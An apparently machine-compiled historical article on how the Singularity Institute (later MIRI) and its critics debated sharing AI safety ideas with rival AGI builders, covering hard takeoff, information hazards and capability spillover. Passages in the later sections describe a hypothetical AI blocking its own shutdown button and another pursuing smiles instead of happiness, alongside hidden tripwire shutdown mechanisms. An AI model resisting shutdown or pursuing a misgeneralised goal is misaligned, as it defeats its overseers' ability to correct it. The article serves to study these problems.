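# Whether and how to share AI safety ideas with rival AGI developers

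## Who held the safety ideas, and who was building AGI?

Between about 2003 and 2013, the Singularity Institute, a small American research charity, argued with its supporters and critics over whether to share its AI safety ideas with other projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's staff thought that such a machine could wipe out humanity if its builders gave it the wrong goals. They also hoped to build one themselves, so the developers they most needed to convince were, at least nominally, their rivals. In early 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

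### AGI, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks people can. Nobody had one in the 2000s, and most AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as chess or speech recognition. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book around 2002 about the more ambitious kind of AI and asking friends for a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, but Goertzel spread it. Goertzel and Legg both went on to lead AGI projects.

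An intelligence explosion might happen next. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, wrote that once machines outdo people at designing AI, they can improve their own intelligence, and the improved machines can then do the same. People in this debate call a very fast version a "hard takeoff".

People who expect a hard takeoff think it could turn a small lead between AGI projects into an enormous one. To use invented numbers, if two projects are six months apart and their systems improve by 50% a year, the leader is about 22% ahead, and the follower can copy it, overtake it or raise the alarm. But if the leader's system starts to redesign itself and doubles in ability every week, it will have doubled 26 times after six months. It will then be about 67 million times as capable as it was, while the follower is only reaching the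 point where the leader took off. Nobody has a good unit for "ability", but this reasoning is why the institute's staff thought the first project would probably decide the outcome for everyone. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the institute, made the same point in an exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together from a phone call and emails. He argued that hard takeoffs are dangerous because nobody can correct or reverse them.

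Much therefore depends on how quickly AI advances. Holden Karnofsky, the other party to that exchange and a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected teams of people and computers to beat computers alone for some time. On that view, a person with a very powerful tool might decide the outcome before any self-rewriting machine existed. Speed was already an issue when *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003), started a long mailing-list dispute with the institute. Goertzel suggested that the two sides differed mainly over how quickly events would move. A safety idea can reach a developer late and still do some good if the change is slow, but in a hard takeoff it has to reach the winning project before that project wins.

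The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean an AGI designed from the start to have goals good for humanity. The problem of building one was later called alignment. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI by its behaviour, as one that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He didn't require designers to copy human feelings of friendship, but he ruled out any solution that works only while the AI is less clever than its makers or believes something false, since a system that keeps improving would outgrow it. Because this standard is demanding, the institute wanted the theory finished before anyone built the machine.

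### The institute and its circle

Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who never attended college (Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). He founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had laid out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and proposed an institution to get there. So the institute's original selling point was building this intelligence rather than safety, and the worry about other builders developed later.

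The organisation was tiny. According to Karnofsky's notes of a February 2011 interview with its staff, it spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000 and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, around $50,000. Some of the younger researchers lived on room, board and $1,500 a month. The staff told Karnofsky that once they had the right groundwork and team, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, several times their entire budget.

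In 2011, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, two researchers at the institute, were trying to publish its ideas in academic journals. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher associated with the institute, wrote about AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became executive director. He found that the institute had been run rather informally. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of the charity, he recalled phoning the institute's official advisers after his appointment. Most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

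In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. This was true only on a narrow reading of "dedicated", because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied AI alongside engineered diseases, nuclear war and other threats to human survival. Tallinn counted between two and five safety-conscious research groups in the world, depending on the definition. Bostrom's group was in a simpler position than the Singularity Institute because it did not plan to build an AGI and so had no project of its own to lose.

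Karnofsky and Tallinn were outsiders who took the problem seriously but reached different conclusions about the institute. Tallinn spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, according to the institute's staff, and became a donor when he found none. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He still didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. When he interviewed its staff the next year, he explained that he saw little in their record that was impressive, and that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly seemed to ignore them.

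### The rival developers

"Rival" is a strong word for the AGI builders of the day, since many of them knew the institute's people well. They formed a small field with its own meetings, starting with a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) collected its proceedings in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*.

Goertzel is the oddest case. In 2008 his company Novamente and the Singularity Institute jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He held the title of Director of Research at the institute while it was helping to fund OpenCog, but by his own account the only research he directed there was OpenCog. He gave this history in an October 2010 essay on the website of the IEET, a futurist think tank. The institute's interest in OpenCog faded when Vassar took over as its leader, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an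 adviser.

By then Goertzel had become a public opponent of its central claim, that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely end the human race. He called this the "Scary Idea." He accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but not that this was likely, and he doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe in advance. He proposed instead to build early systems, something like artificial toddlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Someone who expects a hard takeoff would think it wrong to build first, because an early system might be the last one anybody gets to study. Neither side had data, but Goertzel was right that showing a disaster is probable takes a different argument from showing it is possible. He complained that he had never found a clear written argument that disaster was probable.

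Some of the institute's sympathisers took the rivalry further than its staff did. After Goertzel blogged about OpenCog, several wrote to say they hoped his project would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

Stanford HAI's *Demis Hassabis* records that DeepMind began in London in 2010. Hassabis founded it with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its name first appeared in public that August, on a slide at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history, describes Hassabis's talk there as a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel, after he had spent a year trying to get an invitation. The institute's conference thus gave a new AGI company a place to approach the man it most wanted to meet, who was also the institute's largest donor.

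Legg already knew the safety argument while he was building AGI at DeepMind. He had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, and in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, he gave an interview to LessWrong, the online forum run by the institute. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls the interview revealing for its candour about the risks. He ranked AI first among the dangers of the century.

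Legg had taken his doctorate at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute where Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had both worked on the mathematics of general intelligence. Hutter's best-known result, AIXI, is a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. In 2006 Legg and Hutter used the same approach to define intelligence as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) lists this work as a foundation for the institute's own. It also mentions that Legg once tried and failed to prove limits on anyone's ability to guarantee that future AIs will behave ethically.

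Tallinn thought Google was the one large company really working on AGI, and he described its employee Moshe Looks as the lead developer. He reported that Looks had urged other AI developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is a supporter passing on a friendly remark, so it's weak evidence about what Google's engineers thought. The institute's staff also told Karnofsky that a friend of their community had joined Google's AGI team and that another might follow. They offered this as a sign of outside recognition, though they could as easily have counted it as talent lost to a competitor.

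### Theory first, then the machine

By 2011 the institute's website described a research programme with two phases. Phase I was mostly theory and tools, and the design and engineering of an AGI would become the "central focus" in Phase II. The programme probably dates from Goertzel's time as Director of Research, since it leans heavily on his interests, but the institute still aimed to build an AGI after he left. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a team to build a Friendly AI, and that their mission was to make sure that Friendly AI "gets built before" the unfriendly kind. The institute's leaders and critics debated the feasibility of this plan in January 2013.

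By December 2012, very little AI safety research had been done, and nobody at the Singularity Institute was building an AGI. Muehlhauser told supporters in the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through its conference and LessWrong.

Still, the plan made every other AGI project a competitor. If one finished first without a theory of Friendliness, the institute's work would be worthless and, in its staff's view, everyone would probably die. But a rival who understood the danger and used a sound theory would fulfil the institute's stated mission just as well, so each project was also an audience for its ideas. The institute hoped to recruit from these projects too, and Yudkowsky planned to attend the 2011 AGI conference, held at Google, to make connections for a future Friendly AI team.

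The staff had not always seen rivals as a threat. Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky's 2001 view that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who would also be best able to handle Friendliness. If so, outreach would be simple, because the leading projects would pick up the theory once it was published. Hibbard answered that the most powerful AIs would run on machines costing billions of dollars, and that the corporations and governments that owned those machines, not the researchers, would set the goals. It was a good objection, and it changes the audience for safety ideas from engineers to their employers, who may not be persuaded by the same ideas.

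### Warnings and safety methods

The institute had two kinds of ideas to share, warnings and safety methods. A warning is an argument that AGI could be catastrophic, such as the Scary Idea. A safety method is a technique, theory or test meant to make an AI system safer. Tallinn's example was the "tripwire", an automatic mechanism, hidden from the AGI, that shuts it down if its behaviour strays from what its makers expect.

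A rival developer who accepts the Scary Idea has a reason to slow down or stop, which may mean giving up their project, while one who accepts the tripwire can keep building and add it to their system. Developers would probably welcome methods more readily than warnings, but a method has to exist first and fit the system they are building.

In 2011 the institute had far more warnings than tools to offer. Tallinn said its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, but in the same conversation he said tools were clearly worth more than awareness. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make the tools yet, comparing the attempt to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to whatever people eventually built.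 Tallinn replied that, given the stakes, trying too early was much better than doing nothing.

Some of the institute's work was hard to classify, even in principle, as either safety research or AGI research. Its researchers wanted a theory of how a program could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal. They saw this as a safety method, because a Friendly AI that lost its goals while rewriting itself would no longer be friendly. But anyone who wanted to build a self-improving AI would need the same theory, whatever its goal, and the institute's worries about secrecy began with this overlap.

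## What did the Singularity Institute's leaders and critics disagree about in 2013?

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who were both close to the Singularity Institute, argued on LessWrong that its plan to finish the theory of Friendly AI and then build the AI before anyone else would probably fail. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, they accepted that the institute was ahead on theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to think it would be ahead on building an AGI. Fox was a research associate of the institute around this time, according to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014).

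### Safety for messy machines

Fox and Sotala based their argument on the kind of AGI that others were trying to build. Designs such as Goertzel's OpenCog combined many imperfect techniques and relied on them to interact usefully, sometimes in ways nobody could foresee. A team willing to work this way would move faster than one waiting for a perfect theory, so an unconstrained project would probably build AGI first. They concluded that somebody should also develop safety methods for messy systems, such as ways to prevent unwanted interactions between the parts, or tools for confining an AI before it starts to improve itself.

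Some of the institute's people had told Fox and Sotala that a design with the right theory behind it would be quicker to implement. They reasoned that if safety has to go into the foundations, Friendliness research must settle basic questions of AGI design, and a rival could use the answers to save a lot of effort. Fox and Sotala thought these people overrated the practical value of theory. They pointed out that researchers had only got toy versions of AIXI running, and they expected any program based on the institute's theory to need rough compromises too. A proof of Friendliness could also contain a mistake. If Fox and Sotala were right, the institute had less reason to keep its theory secret, because a rival would gain less from it.

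They put the choice in numbers, which they made up for illustration. One strategy has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. The other has a 40% chance of producing a method that is itself only 40% safe. Multiplying gives the overall chance of a safe outcome:

- complete theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- partial method: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

So the partial method comes out ahead, 16% to 10%. But this comparison leaves out who builds the machine, and either the complete theory or the partial method helps only if the winning project uses it. Suppose the institute keeps the theory to itself and has a one in five chance of finishing first. The theory is then worth 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. A partial method that the institute gives away beats this if the winner is more than 12.5% likely to use it, since 0.16 × 0.125 is also 2%. On these assumptions, the case for sharing is better than Fox and Sotala made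 it look, but it now depends on persuading rivals to use the method.

Fox and Sotala made one large exception, for a hard takeoff soon after the first AGI. In that case, they thought, a messy system would kill everyone, and only the complete theory would be worth pursuing, however slim its chances. But they didn't think anyone could be sure of such a takeoff. They argued that people who say 99% on intuition should usually say about 70%, and that even a 30% chance of a slower takeoff is worth preparing for.

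They conceded that the institute had little money and that the builders of messy systems might be better placed to design safety methods for them. They still wanted the institute to promote safety to other researchers, both as a general principle and by offering theoretical insights those researchers could use in their own safety work.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the post attacked a straw man. He said he had seen many safety ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working when he knew they had none. His main reason was that the risk of failure accumulates when an AI modifies itself. If an AI rewrites itself *n* times, and each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals, the goals survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million risk and a billion rewrites, this is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. A designer therefore has to remove the independent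 risk from each rewrite. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible because the early rewriting happens inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for something like proof.

The formula is correct for independent errors, but other commenters doubted that the errors would be independent. One pointed out that a flaw in the rewriting process is either there or not, so ten clean rewrites are some evidence that there is no large flaw. Another suggested that a later version of the AI might find and fix the bug. The reply was that a bug may damage the part of the AI that recognises bugs, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

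Sotala answered that the post had already granted all this for a hard takeoff, but he doubted that a hard takeoff had to come straight after the first AGI. If there was a gap, some people could keep the early systems from killing everyone while others finished a trustworthy one. He favoured both working on formal theory and working with the people designing messy AGIs, partly because the institute's staff would pick up practical skills they would need later.

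Yudkowsky saw a narrower use for tripwires, the automatic shutdown mechanisms that Tallinn had proposed. He thought they could persuade builders to abandon their whole approach by showing them early on that it was failing. But he expected most builders to patch the fault and carry on, which he considered suicidal.

### Muehlhauser's answers

Fox found these replies unsatisfying, so he reduced the argument to four questions and wrote under each what he took to be the institute's answer. He put only a question mark under the one about secrecy. His version of the institute's answer on whether to spread safety ideas to other AGI projects was "No, it's useless", because designers would have to scrap their work and start again, and practically nobody would be sane enough to do so.

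Muehlhauser, as executive director, then answered all four himself. He said the institute had to decide case by case what to keep secret, and he was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one result. They would discuss low-risk questions in public, though Muehlhauser didn't explain how they judged the risk. Yudkowsky was already writing a series of posts on open problems in Friendly AI.

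Fox had also asked why anyone should expect the institute's design to be ahead of the others. Muehlhauser said it probably wouldn't be, although the institute could try. This was a big concession, because the plan depended on finishing first. He also agreed that no proof could completely guarantee Friendliness and that a safe project would need several layers of protection, some technical and some social.

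If an unsafe project was likely to lead, the institute needed some influence over it. Muehlhauser proposed building strong relationships with the top AGI researchers, working with them on Friendliness and sharing the results with them, while watching for information hazards (the risks of spreading true information). He meant the top researchers 10 to 40 years later, and he doubted that they would be the people working on AGI in 2013. That doubt looks wrong in hindsight, because DeepMind was already three years old, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, met with the institute in October 2013 to argue about strategy.

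He answered "Yes" to spreading safety ideas to other projects, though he warned that Yudkowsky might disagree. He saw a lot of truth in the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But he thought AI researchers could be reached, especially if the arguments were stronger, research on Friendliness had progressed further, and the impending risk from AI were clearer, none of which was the case in early 2013.

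The institute could work on its arguments at any time. Better arguments would mostly improve the warning and answer complaints like Goertzel's.

Research progress would give developers safety methods, or at least show them that the problem was one they could work on. But it would impress only people who could see it, so each result the institute kept secret would weaken its outreach. Muehlhauser didn't say how he would handle this conflict.

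The institute had no control over how clear the risk looked, since that depended on what AI systems could do. Waiting for clearer signs also takes time, and in a hard takeoff they might come too late to be useful. Muehlhauser dropped this condition a few sentences later, when he wrote that outreach probably needed better arguments and more obvious progress before it would work on "even 10% of the most intelligent AI researchers". He thought it might be premature for the moment.

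The 10% was a guess, and the effect of reaching it is hard to predict. Persuading one founder of an AGI company might matter more than persuading a hundred professors. But Shane Legg had accepted the warning and was building AGI at DeepMind anyway.

The institute soon acted in line with the view that outreach should wait for better arguments and visible progress. After three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had also handed its rationality training to a separate organisation and its annual conference to Singularity University. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the shift produced roughly as much public Friendly AI research in one year as in all earlier years combined. Public outreach includes more than talking to AGI developers,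 so this was only partly a decision about rivals.

### Can developers add safety later?

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell kept having conversations with two friends about how bad MIRI's strategy was, and then realised that he didn't really know what the strategy was. So he called a meeting. On 27 October 2013 he and the friends, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, sat down with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, runs to 62 pages. (Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell.)

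Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was producing results for other people to use or preparing to build its own AI. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect to rescue some unknown AGI project decades later by giving it a set of safety results. He thought the winning project didn't have to be MIRI's, but its builders would need to have been far more concerned about safety from the beginning than those of any AI project he saw at the time.

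Yudkowsky had two main reasons. The first was that he expected the rule an AI uses to work out what to value to be about 10% of the problem. The other 90% was designing the rest of the AI so that the rule would keep working while the AI improved itself. MIRI could hand over the rule, but a project that had finished its AI would already have made the design choices that make up the other 90%.

His second reason was that testing a weak AI is a poor guide to how it will behave when it is much stronger. He gave the example of an AI that has made people happy in 10,000 trials, but whose real goal is to produce smiles. It behaves well while pleasing people is the only way to get smiles, but once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude grasp of happiness would fail long before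 it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference between happiness and smiles, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. An AI can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, but failed predictions don't reveal that its goal is wrong. His answer to their objection is sound, since being competent doesn't give an AI the goals its makers intended, but it doesn't show how often ordinary development would lead to the wrong goals.

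Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about behaviour choose a very different architecture from those who only want a working program. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is roughly the worst case for adding safety afterwards.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a general-purpose vision system inside a Friendly AI if Google had released it and had trained it statistically with no thought for safety. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the vision system made no decisions about actions. He was much more nervous about using anything that controlled how the AI rewrote itself. So he thought that someone building a Friendly AI could borrow parts from a messy one, but couldn't make the whole messy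 system Friendly by adding a Friendly design on top.

Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to be built in from the start. He saw "a sliding scale" where the more technical safety work people have done, the later they can add it to a project. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because the developers have to agree before they begin.

Yudkowsky believed that safety must be built in from the start, which would mean persuading rival developers early, but he had the least hope of anyone in the discussion of persuading them. These two beliefs leave MIRI little to do except build the AI itself or find a project that already agrees with it. Steinhardt's view leaves room for a research group that never builds anything, as long as its methods are good enough for someone else to add late in an AI's development.

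Amodei thought the whole disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing internally and why. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he thought AI researchers generally looked first for algorithms that worked and tried to understand them later, if at all. He also said neural networks had lost out, and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around".

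Steinhardt was right about neural networks. The leading AI systems since then have been large neural networks whose workings are hard to understand. Developers do most of their safety training on a network that already exists, which is closer to Steinhardt's picture than to Yudkowsky's. The results are imperfect, and no one has yet tested this training under the runaway self-improvement that worried Yudkowsky most.

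### Working in the open

Late in the meeting Muehlhauser said he was confused by the idea that they disagreed about engaging academics, since he saw that as a large part of his own job. He thought the real disagreement was over information security, specifically whether researchers could tackle most of the problem in public without somebody using their Friendly AI knowledge to build an ordinary AGI. Yudkowsky said the danger was greater because 90% of Friendly AI was building an AI, only to an unusually rigorous standard.

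Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed a large, open academic field, something like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would like this plan much better if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone having learned to build an AGI five years earlier.

Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to use it in certain ways until they were ready, often with a government taking control of it. He called his optimism a hypothesis and suggested looking for historical examples. Nobody at the meeting had done this research, so Karnofsky was relying on his general impression of history and Yudkowsky on his general impression of the present.

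Amodei raised the stranger case of his and Steinhardt's efforts to make science more honest. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that such efforts might be harmful because they could speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said this was harder to argue about scientific debate in particular, but admitted to mixed feelings whenever he read about academic growth. If the worry about helping rivals extends to better science in general, it is difficult to say what MIRI could safely have told anyone.

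### How easily do people rally behind safety?

According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and do something useful, and Yudkowsky replied, "No, it is hard." This dispute is about warnings, and both sides argued almost entirely from anecdote.

Yudkowsky brought up the physicist Leo Szilard. To get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, Szilard first had to win over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then get Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would act on such a letter today. Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had got $100 million from President Obama, though Amodei conceded that it took more than a letter. He added that NASA takes asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund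 synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

Szilard and Church are poor evidence for either side because both were asking a government to fund research, while people who warn about AGI are asking developers for restraint. Yudkowsky came close to making this point when he said he could imagine prominent AI researchers winning $100 million for AI to fight terrorists, but found it much harder to imagine anyone explaining Friendly AI to politicians. The DARPA case is more relevant because it involved restraint, but Amodei described it from memory.

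Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easily governments could understand them, with asteroids the easiest, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought they could understand the first three but not the last two. Much of his pessimism came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity, which in his words "tried academic engagement and it didn't work". Amodei thought Foresight was wrong on the science. He argued that the tiny computers it worried about would run into limits on how they get rid of heat, and that it had no convincing way round this. If he was right, scientists had rejected a weak warning, and Foresight's failure is little evidence of how they would treat a strong one.

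They also disagreed about which parts of the warning AI researchers would accept. Yudkowsky thought the field might come to agree that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He was sure it would not accept that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI that got 90% of them right might produce a future worth almost nothing. Amodei expected the whole field to accept this, at least in principle, once someone explained it properly.

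### Half-solved problems

On safety methods, they disagreed about how much of a problem MIRI had to solve before it could pass the rest to academics. Amodei thought MIRI only needed to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into mathematics. Yudkowsky said he treasured people who could do this but would not rely on finding them. He expected that MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before anyone outside could take it up.

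Yudkowsky's best example was the Löbian obstacle. A program that reasons by formal proof cannot, in general, prove that everything its own proof system proves is true. This makes it hard for such a program to approve a successor that uses the same system. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he thought stating it had been perhaps half the work. He didn't consider it a major barrier to building AI. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times, but had still taken him to mean that it was a real but minor one.

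The summary puts Steinhardt on Amodei's side, but in the transcript he partly supported Yudkowsky. He expected more academics to join in if MIRI did 70% or 80% of the research first, because that would give them an easy paper.

They then tried it out, more or less by accident. Yudkowsky described in English the open problem of designing an AI that pursues a goal, can rewrite itself, and has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is a one. Yudkowsky said this missed the point. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to put its hand between the person and the button. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but thought other problems had to come first.

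This partly supports Yudkowsky, because an able computer scientist began by solving an easier problem than the one he had been given. But a conversation was enough to correct the mistake, and that takes less work than solving 80% of the problem in advance. Steinhardt and MIRI discussed research communication again in a second recorded meeting in January 2014.

This came from Yudkowsky's low opinion of what outsiders would do with the problem. He said that people who invented theories of Friendly AI almost never attacked their own ideas the way computer security experts learn to. Karnofsky thought this was because people didn't take the subject seriously, and expected it to change once good academics took the subject up for whatever reason. When Steinhardt said there was plenty of incentive to work out how an AI should learn its goals, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't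 know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in 30 years.

Academic interest in the subject, at least, came much sooner. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that by June 2014 AI researchers were starting to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it. MIRI had heard this second-hand, and credited outreach by university-linked groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's conversations at AI conferences. Karnofsky had been right that academics would listen to a warning, and Yudkowsky that they would then want well-defined problems.

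| | Sharing | Persuading | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Sotala | Offer warnings and theoretical insights to other projects | Worth trying | Now, alongside the theory |
| Muehlhauser | Yes, but decide on secrecy case by case | Possible, but not yet for even 10% of the best researchers | Arguments and research first |
| Yudkowsky | Publish some open problems; most Friendly AI work could also help build AGI | Hard | Theory now, since safety must go in from the start |
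| Karnofsky | Build a large, open academic field | Relatively easy | Outreach now; the hardest technical problems once better AI tools exist |
| Steinhardt | Give academics well-explained problems | Easier if MIRI does much of the work first | More technical work lets developers add safety later |
| Amodei | Explain the problems in plain English | Relatively easy | Concern may rise sharply once AGI looks close |

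## Can a safety idea help someone build a dangerous AI?

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky's main objection to working in public was that most of the knowledge needed for Friendly AI would also help people build an ordinary AGI. If he was right, publishing a safety method could bring forward the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### Information hazards

The risk that a safety idea helps someone build a dangerous AI is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He listed dozens of types, of which data, idea and attention hazards matter most here.

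A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be enough for a capable developer, and even showing that something is possible can help imitators. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm, and learning which ones worry the defenders can save them a lot of searching.

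Working code for a self-improving AI would be a data hazard. The Singularity Institute had little code, so it worried mostly about idea hazards, such as a theory of how a program can rewrite itself while keeping its goals. Its warnings were closer to attention hazards. They contained hardly any instructions, but they drew attention to the idea that AGI might be possible and enormously powerful. Some of them attracted founders and money to the field.

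Bostrom also thought that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because someone who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His paper therefore provides a vocabulary for arguing about secrecy, but not a way to decide when to keep a secret.

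### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Capability spillover happens when a safety idea unintentionally helps people build more powerful AI. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, used two examples from mathematics to explain why spillover is hard to predict.

Soares's harmless example was interval arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, so a long calculation can build up an error that nobody notices. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number is between 1.9 and 2.1, the method guarantees that its square root is between 1.378 and 1.450. The extra bookkeeping doesn't speed up the calculation, and the only reason to do it is to know how large the error could be. If MIRI's theory of alignment turned out to be like interval arithmetic, Soares wanted to spread it as widely as possible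 so that AI developers would adopt it.

Soares's worrying example was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it can't sort photographs of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. He was much less sure that publishing a theory of alignment would do any good if it turned out to be like probability theory in this way.

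When a safety idea is new, it can be hard to tell whether it will help someone build a dangerous AI. Nobody reading Thomas Bayes in the 1760s could have foreseen image classifiers. Soares concluded that MIRI should delay releasing its results, possibly for a long time. But this argument applies to almost any basic science, and it leaves open how long MIRI should wait.

Soares acknowledged that if existing deep learning was already close to AGI, new theory would have little time to influence how people built it, and the risk of spillover would be small. Some of his colleagues thought it plausible that deep learning was that close, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. The leading systems have come from deep learning, so MIRI's theory would probably have added little to them.

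### Early caution

The institute was wary of publishing long before it had a formal policy. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky named patents and commercial products among the achievements that would raise his opinion of it. The staff answered that releasing knowledge with "general applicability for building AGI" could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits. He thought people with unusual insight into AGI ought to be able to produce something in a harmless area like speech recognition or translation. He thought this would earn them money and credibility, and show them whether they were as good as they believed. The staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing it and could change their minds.

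Karnofsky had a good point about credibility, because outsiders can't tell a group that hides its best work from one that has no good work. But his examples of harmless work look less harmless now. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation.

A LessWrong commenter on the institute's side later said that calling this an interview with the institute was a lie. Karnofsky had mainly spoken to Jasen Murray, who ran the programme for visiting fellows, and the commenter believed that no leader had seen the notes. Karnofsky replied that Vassar, the president, had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Willey had both sent corrections before publication, which the commenter admitted not knowing. The notes are still a rough record of a conversation, but the leaders could have corrected the remark about publishing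 and didn't.

Muehlhauser made a similar point more dramatically in 2012. He wanted the institute to write a document called "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" for people who had accepted the warning and wanted to know what to work on, but he proposed to include only part of the research agenda. He wrote that much of the rest should stay secret for the same reasons as "the DNA for a synthesized supervirus".

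The comparison with a viral genome was poor. A suitable laboratory could follow a genome like a recipe, which makes it a data hazard, while the institute's unpublished work was an idea hazard at most. But Muehlhauser didn't propose keeping everything secret, and he hoped a broad research community would help with the safe problems. One reader later asked whether any other Friendly AI organisation took donations and censored its research less.

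### The case for open development

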